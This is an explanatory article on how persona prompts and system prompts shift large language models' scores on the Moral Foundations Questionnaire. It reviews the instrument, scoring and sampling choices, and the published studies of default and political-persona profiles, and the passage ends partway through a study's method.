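# How personas and system prompts change language models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

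## Moral foundations, the questionnaire, and how a model is made to answer it

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is a survey that psychologists wrote to score how much weight people put on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity when judging right and wrong. Since about 2022, AI researchers have also given it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by predicting what comes next. A model's scores change when a researcher tells it to answer as a conservative or as a Nigerian, and they can change when the researcher only rewords the question or puts unrelated text in front of it. Interpreting these changes requires knowing what the questionnaire measures in people and how researchers get a score from a model's text.

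### The five foundations

For decades, moral psychologists mostly studied justice, rights and welfare. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, argued that this focus leaves out much of what conservatives, and many people outside the West, regard as moral. Earlier researchers working in India, Brazil and the United States had found that less Westernized people treat food, sex, clothing, prayer and gender roles as moral matters even when no one is harmed.

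Moral foundations theory is an attempt to widen the list of moral concerns. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Craig Joseph searched lists of virtues from many cultures for widespread concerns that already had a plausible published evolutionary explanation. The standard version of the theory has five such concerns, called foundations.

| Foundation | Proposed evolutionary root | An idea that belongs to it |
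|---|---|---|
| Care | Empathy and attachment | It matters whether an act made someone suffer |
| Fairness | Trading favours (reciprocal altruism) | It is wrong to deny people their rights |
| Loyalty | Coalitions, and watchfulness for traitors | People should stand by their family even when a relative has done wrong |
| Authority | Hierarchy among primates | Children need to learn respect for authority |
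| Purity | Disgust and the avoidance of contamination | Some acts are wrong because they are disgusting, even if they hurt no one |

Older papers call care "harm" and loyalty "ingroup", and some call purity "sanctity".

Graham and colleagues call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations, because they tie people into groups and duties. Graham and colleagues expected this split to account for much of the disagreement between liberals and conservatives in the United States. It does not match left and right exactly. Socialist governments have at times put the group far above the individual, and libertarians, who prize individual liberty, often count as part of the right.

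Moral foundations theorists hold that the foundations are innate, in the sense of a first draft that experience then edits. This does not apply to a language model, which has no evolutionary history. A researcher who gives a model the MFQ can use its items and scoring key but needs another explanation for the scores.

### The MFQ-30 and the MFQ-2

Most studies that give the questionnaire to language models use the MFQ-30, a 30-item form that dates from 2008. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) presented it formally. Fifteen of the items are relevance items, each of which names a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel. The respondent rates how relevant it is to deciding what is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). The other fifteen are agreement items, statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue",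 which the respondent rates from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each foundation has three items of each kind, and its score is the mean of the six ratings. The five means make up a profile.

Many copies of the questionnaire have 32 items instead of 30. The extra two check whether respondents are paying attention. In one, respondents rate how relevant it is to morality whether someone was good at math. In the other, they rate their agreement with the statement that it is better to do good than to do bad. A person who rates math skill as extremely relevant to morality is probably not reading the questions. Neither item is scored, which is why *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes a 30-question inventory but prints 32 questions.

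The two halves measure slightly different things. Graham, Haidt and Nosek treated relevance ratings as people's theories about their own moral judgment, which may differ from the judgments they actually make. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed five samples totalling 464,229 people and found that a statistical model of the MFQ fits much better when it treats relevance and judgment items as separate kinds. A foundation score averages the two kinds together, for both people and language models.

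Mohammad Atari and colleagues, including Graham and Haidt, revised the questionnaire in *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023). (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, like the societies most of psychology's volunteers come from.) The main change in their version, the MFQ-2, is that it splits the MFQ-30's fairness scale into equality and proportionality. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) define equality in *D3CODE* as "equal treatment and equal outcome for individuals", so a person who values it may think it unfair that some children inherit a fortune and others nothing. Proportionality means that people get rewards in line with their merit or contribution, which is violated when a lazy worker earns as much as a diligent one. The MFQ-2 keeps care, loyalty, authority and purity, so it has six foundations with six statements each, and scores run from 1 to 5.

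PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that the final round of development began with 50 candidate items and 3,902 participants in 19 nations, and that the researchers discarded 14 items. Reliability, or how consistently participants answered the items within a scale, ranged from .73 to .95, where 1 is perfect.

The change of scale makes it easy to misread comparisons between studies. A 3 is above the midpoint of the MFQ-30 but at the midpoint of the MFQ-2. Some researchers also recode the MFQ-30, as in the human study *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*, where ratings run from 1 to 6.

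### What people score

Graham and colleagues found that liberals weight care and fairness well above the other moral foundations, while conservatives weight all the foundations more evenly. They tested this in several ways. Nearly every study of models compares its results with this finding.

In the first study, 1,613 visitors to a research website, 902 of them liberal and 264 conservative, rated 15 relevance items. Conservatives rated care and fairness somewhat lower than liberals did, and loyalty, authority and purity (the binding foundations) higher. But people across the spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals did not on average dismiss the binding foundations. A second study of 2,212 Americans added statements to agree or disagree with. In that study, politics predicted scores on the binding foundations more strongly than scores on care and fairness. The standardized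 coefficients were .67 for loyalty, .62 for authority and .57 for purity, against −.32 for care and −.43 for fairness (a positive sign means conservatives scored higher).

When the researchers asked how much money people would want for acts such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship, conservatives again asked for more on the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals asked for only slightly more than conservatives on care, and once the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and religious attendance, conservatives asked for slightly more on both care and fairness. The researchers attributed this to a general reluctance among conservatives to trade moral rules for money. Whatever the cause, the political difference on the binding foundations is more robust than the one on care and fairness.

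The samples were website volunteers, so Graham and colleagues caution against reading the exact means as those of any population. Some scales also had low reliability, only .39 for the three authority items in the first study. As a rough guide, the self-scoring form in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) gives the average politically moderate American's scores as 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity, each out of 30. Dividing by six converts these to about 3.4, 3.4, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.1 on the 0-to-5 scale.

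UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* splits fairness into equality and proportionality. It describes progressives as putting care and especially equality first and conservatives as valuing all six foundations, with proportionality as common ground between them.

### Whether the scores mean the same thing everywhere

Psychologists disagree about whether the MFQ-30 measures the same thing in different cultures, a property called measurement invariance. Under metric invariance, the weaker form, each item is related to its foundation equally strongly in the groups being compared. Scalar invariance also requires that people from different groups who care equally about purity, for example, give the same average rating to a purity item. Without scalar invariance, a gap between two nations' mean scores may only reflect differences in how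 people read the items or use the scale.

Graham and colleagues had some evidence that the questionnaire works similarly across groups. They divided their first sample into American, British and other participants, and found that the model fitted about as well when each item had to relate to its foundation in the same way in all three groups as it did without that requirement. But the sample was small by the standards of this literature, and it covered only relevance items. Psychologists later compared Americans with Iranians, and Black with White Americans, and found that scalar invariance failed.

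A more basic objection is that five may not be the right number of foundations, even within one population. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, ran five studies with 11,496 participants in total and found that none of the earlier models fitted adequately. Their replacement model keeps care and fairness, separates purity from sanctity and loyalty to clan from loyalty to country, and narrows authority to hierarchy. Individualizing and binding remain as broader factors above these seven. They also found a general factor that partly reflects acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content.

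Atari and colleagues built the MFQ-2 on data from 25 populations, and its structure is more consistent across nations than the MFQ-30's. The dispute about the MFQ-30 still matters because many researchers rank language models by how far their scores on it are from the means of national samples. They also assume, mostly without testing, that an item works the same way in a person and in a language model.

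### The individualizing-binding gap

A profile has five numbers, and the liberal-conservative pattern is a statement about the difference between two groups of them. The individualizing-binding gap puts that difference into one figure:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{C + F}{2} - \frac{L + A + P}{3}$$

where the letters stand for the scores on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Here is an example with invented ratings on the MFQ-30.

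| Foundation | Relevance ratings | Agreement ratings | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 2 | 25 | 4.17 |
| Fairness | 4, 5, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 26 | 4.33 |
| Loyalty | 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 15 | 2.50 |
| Authority | 2, 1, 3 | 4, 2, 2 | 14 | 2.33 |
| Purity | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 10 | 1.67 |

Care and fairness average 4.25, while loyalty, authority and purity average 2.17. The gap of 2.08 looks strongly liberal, since the average moderate American in the figures above has a gap of about 0.89. A gap of zero would mean equal weight on the two groups of foundations, and the possible range on the MFQ-30 is −5 to 5.

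Subtracting the binding mean from the individualizing mean largely cancels out a general tendency to agree, because a respondent who rates everything a point higher gets the same gap. It also cancels out the difference between 0-to-5 and 1-to-6 coding. The 1-to-6 study mentioned above reports an individualizing mean of 4.60 and a binding mean of 3.28, and its gap of 1.32 can be compared with the others without conversion. An MFQ-2 gap can't be compared directly with these because the MFQ-2 scale has one point fewer and the researcher must first decide how to classify proportionality.

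The gap also loses information. Profiles of 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 both have a gap of 2, and a persona that raises loyalty by a point and lowers purity by a point does not change the gap.

### Getting a rating out of a model

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word, or a digit), and software picks one. To get a rating, a researcher writes a prompt containing the item, the scale and instructions for the format of the reply. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) instruct the model to start with an integer from 0 to 5 and then give its reasoning, and a script extracts the integer. The written explanation comes after the rating and so cannot influence it, though any hidden reasoning the model did first could.

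The researcher can send the items one at a time or all together. Pasting the whole questionnaire into one prompt takes a single request and resembles filling in a paper form. But the model then produces each rating with its earlier ones in the context, so item order can affect the result. Costa and colleagues send one item per request for this reason, and Abdulhai and colleagues repeat the full instructions before each question.

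Then there is chance. How much of it enters depends on temperature, a setting that controls how far the software strays from the most probable token. If $z_n$ is the model's raw score for the digit $n$, the probability of that digit among the six ratings at temperature $T$ is

$$p_n(T) = \frac{e^{z_n/T}}{\sum_{m=0}^{5} e^{z_m/T}}$$

Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 answers only 3 or 4, and gives a 4 three times as often as a 3. Its average rating is 3.75. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds of a 4 over a 3 rise to 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, and the average is almost exactly 4. Costa and colleagues ran their main tests at 0.1. Abdulhai and colleagues used 0, where the software always picks the most probable token.

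A single reply may be a fluke, so researchers ask each question repeatedly and combine the replies. Costa and colleagues ask ten times and take the mean. Abdulhai and colleagues ask 50 times and take the majority vote, arguing that a mean can produce an answer, such as 2.7, that no human respondent could give. The two methods can give very different results. If ten replies consist of four 0s, three 4s and three 5s, the majority vote is 0 and the mean is 2.7. The objection to means seems weak, since a foundation score is already an average of six items, and a majority vote hides disagreement among the replies. At low temperature the two methods mostly agree.

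Repeating an identical prompt at a temperature of 0 should produce nearly identical replies, but Abdulhai and colleagues varied the prompt. Each prompt included a worked example, a sentence such as "The sky is blue" with an arbitrary rating, and they rotated that rating. For an older GPT-3 model, davinci-002, the replies to the first ten questions had standard deviations between about 0.45 and 1.17. Most of that spread presumably came from the example's arbitrary rating.

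If a company's interface exposes next-token probabilities, researchers can use the probabilities of the six digits to compute the expected rating, $\sum n\,p_n$, and its variance without sampling. Costa and colleagues did this for five OpenAI models, and the results agreed well with 50 repeated samples per question at three higher temperatures. OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, so a digit is sometimes missing from the list, but two ways of filling in the missing probabilities gave almost the same results. Many companies do not expose these probabilities, so researchers have to sample their models' answers.

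Some replies contain no usable rating. Costa and colleagues retried the questions that produced them, and if a model still refused to answer a question under some persona, they dropped that persona from that model's results. Abdulhai and colleagues left out Ada, another GPT-3 model, because its replies had little to do with the questions.

### Personas, system prompts and the bare question

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person or type of person. Abdulhai and colleagues used prompts as short as "You are politically liberal." Costa and colleagues tell the model that it is role-playing a persona, then give it a description of the persona and the question. They use 100 descriptions, 30 items and ten repeats, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. From the replies they compute moral susceptibility (S), which is how far a model's mean ratings differ between personas,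 and moral robustness (R), which is how repeatable the ratings are within the same persona.

Psychologists had done something similar with people. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, had 2,212 Americans complete the MFQ either as themselves or as they thought a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. The answers given for typical liberals and conservatives exaggerated the real differences between the two groups. A model that exaggerates conservatives' moral views when told to be conservative is therefore making an error that people also make.

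A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation and that the model has been trained to treat as standing instructions. A persona prompt is defined by its content, so a researcher can put it in the system prompt or in the user's message along with the question. A system prompt can also contain instructions unrelated to personas, such as a request for short answers. Companies usually write one for their own chat products. Researchers mostly reach the same models through a programming interface, where they can write their own system prompt or leave it empty, so their results may not match what a user of the product would see.

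In the no-persona condition, the prompt contains only the questionnaire task, and the resulting scores are the model's default profile. Abdulhai and colleagues assumed that this profile reflects the answers a model "might give in any application". That is a strong assumption, because even a bare prompt contains a scale, a format and sometimes a worked example. Current chat models also go through post-training, which comes after they learn to predict text and teaches them to present a helpful character, the assistant persona. The default profile may belong to that character.

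## What models score when no persona is given

With no persona in the prompt, most language models score far higher on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. Costa and colleagues asked 15 models each MFQ-30 question ten times without a persona, one question at a time. On the 0-to-5 scale, the models averaged 4.11 on care, 4.41 on fairness, 2.53 on loyalty, 2.55 on authority and 1.95 on purity, an individualizing-binding gap of 1.92.

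| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 3.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4.50 | 4.33 | 1.82 | 2.33 | 0.83 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.50 | 4.72 | 2.57 | 2.32 | 1.37 | 2.52 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.02 | 4.88 | 2.17 | 2.40 | 1.37 | 2.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.50 | 4.82 | 2.92 | 2.48 | 1.35 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.26 | 2.35 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
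| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.35 | 4.97 | 2.82 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Grok 4 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 2.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 | 1.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.17 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.07 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.00 | 4.73 | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.32 | 1.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.12 | 4.83 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 2.28 | 1.62 |
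| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.33 |
| Average of the 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Average moderate American (2008 form) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 | 0.89 |

Thirteen of the 15 gaps are at least 1.6, compared with 0.89 for the average moderate American. Most of the difference comes from the individualizing foundations, care and fairness. The average model scores 0.7 higher than the average moderate American on care and 1.0 higher on fairness, but only 0.1 to 0.2 lower on each of the binding foundations.

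GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, is the clearest exception. Its five scores all lie between 3.13 and 3.95, so it rates purity about as highly as care, while GPT-4.1 scores 0.98 on purity. A nearly flat profile like Nano's could mean that a model weighs the five foundations evenly, or that it gives similar ratings whatever the question.

The newest model in the table, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in October 2025, so the table has no scores for models released in 2026.

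### Claude Sonnet 4.5's row of twos

Costa and colleagues report strange scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2.00 ± 0.00 for care, loyalty and authority, 3.00 ± 1.00 for fairness and 2.50 ± 0.50 for purity. The number after the ± is a standard error, which in this table reflects how much the ratings differ between the questions within a foundation. For example, five 4s and one 3 would give Claude Haiku 4.5's fairness score of 3.83 ± 0.17. A score of 2.00 ± 0.00 therefore means that every question that counted got a 2.

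If Sonnet answered all 18 questions on care, loyalty and authority, it rated someone's suffering as only slightly relevant to morality and slightly disagreed with every statement about compassion, loyalty and respect. The fairness score of 3.00 ± 1.00 is even odder, because if all six questions got whole-number ratings, they must have been three 5s, a 3 and two 0s. A simpler explanation is that only two fairness questions counted, one rated 2 and the other 4. Likewise, two purity questions rated 2 and 3 would give 2.50 ± 0.50. On this reading, Sonnet declined most of the questions, and its scores are based on the few it answered.

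The failure counts Costa and colleagues report don't fit that reading well. They list 24 failed rows for Sonnet. If a row is one reply, 24 failures could remove at most two questions, since each question got ten replies. But they don't separate the failures by condition, and the count may not include the no-persona run. GPT-4o has the same two entries in the failure table as Sonnet (24 failed rows and 37 failures in total), which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

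The paper does not report how many valid answers are behind each no-persona score. Missing answers could explain Sonnet's row, as could a tendency to choose 2 when it has no assigned role. With personas, Sonnet's ratings move about as much as the average model's, so it can use the rest of the scale. The row is poor evidence about Sonnet's values. Without it, the average gap rises from 1.92 to 2.04.

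DeepSeek V3.1's care score of 4.50, with a standard error of 0.50, matches five answers of 5 and one of 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout show a similar pattern, with one care question scored far below the rest. A likely candidate is the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being, which a model could reject as too absolute while still rating harm as very important.

### Judging concrete acts

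Two other studies measured models without personas, but they used short descriptions of wrongdoing instead of the MFQ. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 of these vignettes, which come from a set that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. In each, someone violates a single foundation or only breaks a social convention, and the respondent rates how wrong the act is from 0 to 4. For example, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway (care), or an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty). The vignettes also cover liberty, which some versions of the theory count as a sixth foundation.

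Kirgis sent each vignette as a separate request, using each company's default settings. He averaged ten replies per vignette, or used token probabilities where a company provided them. He compared the results with the ratings of Clifford's American respondents, whom he describes as nationally representative. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less bad. The biggest difference was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests this is because loyalty often conflicts with honesty in these vignettes and companies train models to be honest, but he didn't test that explanation.

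He also found that almost every company's larger, more capable models were further from the human ratings than its smaller ones. The MFQ-30 scores only partly fit this pattern. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the gap falls from 3.07 for the full model to 2.52 for Mini and 0.47 for Nano. Another version of the paper by Costa and colleagues also gives scores for the GPT-5 family, where the gaps are 2.90, 2.14 and 0.97. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a larger gap than the bigger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

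Kirgis also checked whether the foundations group together in models as the theory predicts. Models that judged loyalty violations harshly also tended to judge authority and purity violations harshly. But care and fairness were not strongly related, and care correlated with purity and authority. Kirgis thinks this is because every company trains its models to avoid toxic output. Another possibility is that some models give harsher ratings than others on every foundation, which would create correlations between foundations that are otherwise barely related.

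Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave 90 vignettes from the same set to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3. They typed the prompts into the companies' public chat pages, where the company's own system prompt usually applies. Before the first vignette, they told the model that it was taking part in a study of ethical decision-making and that its answers should reflect consistent, learned patterns of moral reasoning. So the models had no persona, but they did have these instructions and probably a company system prompt. The researchers ran the set five times, in a different order each time.

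All six models rated care and fairness violations as worse than binding violations, by between 0.53 points (Grok 3) and 0.93 points (Claude) on the 0-to-4 scale. The study has no human ratings to compare with, so this difference isn't evidence of a liberal slant. Kirgis found that models and Americans put the foundations in roughly the same order of severity, so people would probably also rate the care and fairness violations in these vignettes as worse. For example, laughing at an amputee, a care violation, is worse than joking about your employer's bad year, a binding violation.

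Oliver and colleagues also measured how stable the ratings were across runs. They used an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when a model separates worse acts from milder ones in the same way on every run, and near 0 when its ratings on one run do little to predict its ratings on the next. The correlation was 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 0.05 for Gemini's loyalty ratings alone. A value that low can result from erratic answers, or from the model giving nearly every loyalty vignette the same rating, which leaves almost no differences for a second run to reproduce.

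After each run the researchers told the model that its answers had revealed coherent moral patterns and asked it to describe its own politics and religion. Human coders classed 21 of the 30 political answers as progressive and 24 of the 30 religious answers as secular humanist. These self-descriptions are weaker evidence than the ratings because the models wrote them after being told they had a pattern.

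The paper has some mistakes. It reports 2,700 ratings per model, but five runs of 90 vignettes make 450, and 2,700 is the total for all six models. The results section lists loyalty as the lowest-rated foundation, while the discussion lists liberty. The paper also reports a temperature of 0, which public chat pages don't normally offer.

### Profiles that do not come from values

A questionnaire score reflects a respondent's values only if the answers depend on the content of the questions. A model's answers can fail to do so in several ways.

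A model may avoid taking sides, but the MFQ-30 has no neutral option. The middle of its six-point scale falls between 2 and 3, which mean "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree" on the agreement items. Such a model has to pick one of them, and picking 3 every time instead of 2 raises all its scores by a full point.

Such answers can look quite human. The average moderate American's scores run from 2.1 to 3.4, so a program that ignores the questions and answers 3 to everything is off by 0.45 points per foundation on average. That is about as close as the average of the 15 models in the table, which is off by 0.44, and much closer than GPT-4.1, which is off by 1.11.

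Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave a Norwegian version of the questionnaire to six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and compared the results with those of 1,282 Norwegians. By their attention check, only half the models engaged with the questionnaire. The other half gave flat or middling answers that looked near-human on average but did not track the content of the items. At least one of these models engaged only when given a persona prompt. If that is common, part of the measured effect of a persona is the model starting to answer the questions at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5's row of twos may be another case of a model not engaging.

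A model may also tend to agree with most of what it reads, which raises every score. GPT-4.1 Nano's profile, with every foundation above 3, is consistent with this. The gap cancels out a uniform tendency to agree, but only while no score has reached the top of the scale. GPT-4o Mini already scores 5.00 on care, so more agreement could raise its binding scores but not its care score, which would shrink the gap. The unscored math item could reveal a model that agrees with most statements, but Costa and colleagues used only the 30 scored questions, so we can't tell from their data whether Nano would have failed that check.

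Refusals also distort scores, because if a model declines sensitive questions, its foundation score is the mean of only the questions it answered. Costa and colleagues retried until they got a number, which fills in the missing ratings, but the replies that finally contain a number may not be typical of the model. Most of the failures they describe were not refusals but replies that opened with words such as "As a" and gave the rating later. The number of failed rows ranged from 4 for GPT-4.1 to 1,924 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kirgis told models to reply with only a number and put any comment on the next line. This kind of instruction probably reduces refusals, but it also produces ratings from models that would otherwise have declined to give one.

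Finally, models have very probably seen the questionnaire in training. The MFQ-30 and its scoring key have been public since 2008, along with many descriptions of how liberals and conservatives answer. A model could reproduce a familiar pattern of answers without showing a similar pattern in other tasks. The vignettes have been public since 2015 and have the same weakness. Researchers could test for this by writing new items, but Costa and colleagues, Kirgis, and Oliver and colleagues all used published ones.

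### Liberal or conservative compared with whom

Researchers often describe a model's default profile as liberal or conservative, but the label depends on which people they compare it with. GPT-5 Nano's gap of 0.97 looks slightly liberal next to the average moderate American's 0.89, but conservative next to the 1.32 of the participants in *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*.

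The choice of human comparison group may also explain an apparent contradiction about model size. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Abdulhai and colleagues found that larger models match human moral and political values more closely, while Kirgis found that larger models are further from people. The two studies used different instruments and human samples, so both findings could be right. For example, a model that moves towards the typical answers of American liberals gets closer to that group but further from the national average.

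Whether a model looks liberal or conservative can also depend on which foundations a researcher looks at. DeepSeek V3 scores higher than the average moderate American on all five, so it would look conservative on loyalty, authority and purity alone, and liberal on care and fairness alone. The gap between the two groups of scores is 1.75, which puts it on the liberal side.

Conservatives weight the foundations more evenly than liberals do, so any response habit that flattens a model's profile shrinks the gap and makes the model look more conservative. A model that answered 2 to every question would have a gap of 0, well below the moderate American's. GPT-4.1 Nano (0.47) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.33) would both count as more conservative than the average moderate, even if GPT-4.1 Nano was only agreeing with everything and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had left most of the questions unanswered.

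## Political labels and demographic life stories

A political persona gives researchers a human group to compare the model with. If they tell a model that it is conservative, its scores should resemble those of people who call themselves conservative. The default profile has no such obvious counterpart, so whether it looks liberal or conservative depends on the comparison group.

Several researchers have found that models told to be liberal usually score fairly close to real liberals. Models told to be conservative miss real conservatives by more, and sometimes by more than the same models do with no persona. A persona can caricature people by exaggerating the real difference between liberals and conservatives, but it can also be inaccurate because it barely changes the model's default scores or agrees with every statement more than people do.

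### A conservative GPT-3

Abdulhai and colleagues ran an early version of this check on four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, all now outdated. They gave each model the MFQ-30 with no persona, then again after a sentence such as "You are politically liberal." They compared the profiles with those of liberals, moderates and conservatives in three human samples: the 1,613 website visitors from the 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek, a sample of Americans, and a sample of South Korean students.

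Their distance measure is the sum of the absolute errors on the five foundations:

$$D = \sum_{f} |m_f - h_f|$$

where $m_f$ is the model's score on foundation $f$ and $h_f$ is the human group's mean. A model that is half a point off on every foundation has a distance of 2.5.

With no persona, four of the five models were closest to a conservative group, and davinci-003 was closest to Korean moderates. Some of these matches mean little. The GPT-3 model Curie was 3.50 from its nearest group, or 0.7 points per foundation, and PaLM was almost as close to Korean moderates (0.93) as to Korean conservatives (0.90). The larger GPT-3 model davinci-002 was a closer match than Curie, at 1.23 from the website conservatives. But it gave the five foundations fairly similar scores, and similar scores across foundations resemble a conservative profile regardless of the cause.

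The political prompts changed davinci-002's distances as follows.

| Prompt | Website liberals | Website moderates | Website conservatives | US conservatives | Korean conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Liberal | 2.53 | 1.92 | 2.64 | 4.07 | 2.67 |
| Moderate | 3.37 | 1.48 | 1.77 | 2.23 | 1.03 |
| Conservative | 6.03 | 3.48 | 2.44 | 2.90 | 2.97 |

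Telling GPT-3 that it was conservative doubled its distance from the website conservatives and also took it further from the American and Korean ones. It moved two points further from the website liberals and moderates as well, so it did move away from the liberal end, as instructed. The mismatch with conservatives arose partly because the prompt lowered the model's fairness score, whereas real conservatives still rate fairness highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 had absorbed "a sort of caricature of political conservatism" from its training text.

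The row for the moderate prompt supports that suggestion. In all three samples, the model was closer to real conservatives when told to be moderate than when told to be conservative.

The liberal prompt worked better, but not as well as the paper claims. It moved the model closer to liberals in every sample, but the model ended up closest to them only in the Korean sample. Among the website visitors and the Americans, it was still slightly closer to moderates. These results come from one model, and Curie, Babbage, davinci-003 and PaLM did not adapt to the political prompts in the same way.

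### One-line labels on open-weight models

Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, repeated the exercise on 12 newer open-weight models with 7 billion to 176 billion parameters. He tested each model in four conditions: no persona, conservative, moderate and liberal. The persona was a single line telling the model that it was, for example, "politically and ethically Conservative". He asked each question separately and had each model complete the questionnaire 50 times per condition, for a total of 2,400 questionnaires.

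The example prompt printed in the paper lists six labels, from 0 to 5, but mistakenly limits the model's answers to 1 through 5, so a model that follows the prompt can't choose 0. If the experiment used the same wording, liberal personas couldn't have rated purity items at 0, while conservative personas could still have rated them at 5. That could make the liberal personas look more accurate than they are.

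Münker first measured how much a model's answers to the same question varied over the 50 repeats. The average variance was 0.150 with no persona, 0.184 for liberal, 0.372 for moderate and 0.237 for conservative. He suggests that "moderate" may be the most ambiguous of the three labels. But these averages cover only seven of the 12 models, and one of them, Qwen 72B, has a variance of 1.122 with the moderate persona. Without Qwen, the averages are 0.157 with no persona, 0.156 for liberal, 0.248 for moderate and 0.258 for conservative. Münker writes that personas consistently increased the variance, but all three did so in only two of the seven models, Qwen 72B and Llama 2 70B.

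Münker then compared each persona with the matching human group in the same three samples that Abdulhai and colleagues used. The average distance over the 12 models and three samples was 0.665 for liberal personas and 0.972 for conservative ones. He describes this measure as a mean squared error in the text but as an absolute difference in the table caption.

The numbers show that the caption is right. For nine of the 12 models, the conservative persona is exactly 0.350 closer to American conservatives than to American moderates. Squared errors would not give the same figure for nine different models, but absolute differences do if the persona's score on each foundation lies outside the range between the two groups. Suppose moderates average 2.8 on authority and conservatives 3.2. A persona that scores 4 or 5 is 0.4 closer to the conservatives, while one that scores 3 is equally far from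 both groups. So in these nine models the conservative persona was more extreme than both groups, though an absolute distance does not show whether its score on a given foundation was too high or too low.

In at least eight of the 12 models, as with GPT-3, the "moderate" persona's scores were closer to those of real American conservatives than the "conservative" persona's scores were.

The figures of 0.665 and 0.972 show that the models imitate liberals more accurately than conservatives, which Münker reads as a left-leaning bias. But a model that exaggerates its conservative persona isn't leaning left, and his comparison with human groups omits the no-persona condition, which would be the natural place to look for a lean.

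### Labels compared with life stories

Chatbot users rarely introduce themselves with a political label and are more likely to mention a job, a town or a church. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) tested whether such details also shift a model's moral profile. They used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model they chose because it has few guardrails.

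They gave the models agreement statements from the 2009 study by Graham and colleagues, without the relevance items, under three conditions:

- In the default condition, the prompt contained only the task and the scale.
- In the label condition, it also told the model to answer from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, "while not centering or emphasizing this theme".
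- In the life-story condition, it described a fictional person in a few sentences.

The researchers wrote 28 life stories, 14 liberal and 14 conservative, based on Pew Research Center surveys of the traits associated with different political views in the United States. In one story, John Davidson is a 61-year-old Protestant who started work right after high school and owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa that is losing business to big chains. In another, Sarah Kim is a 35-year-old atheist and urban planner in Seattle who has just been promoted and organizes neighbourhood art festivals. Each story contains four to nine of the traits on Pew's lists.

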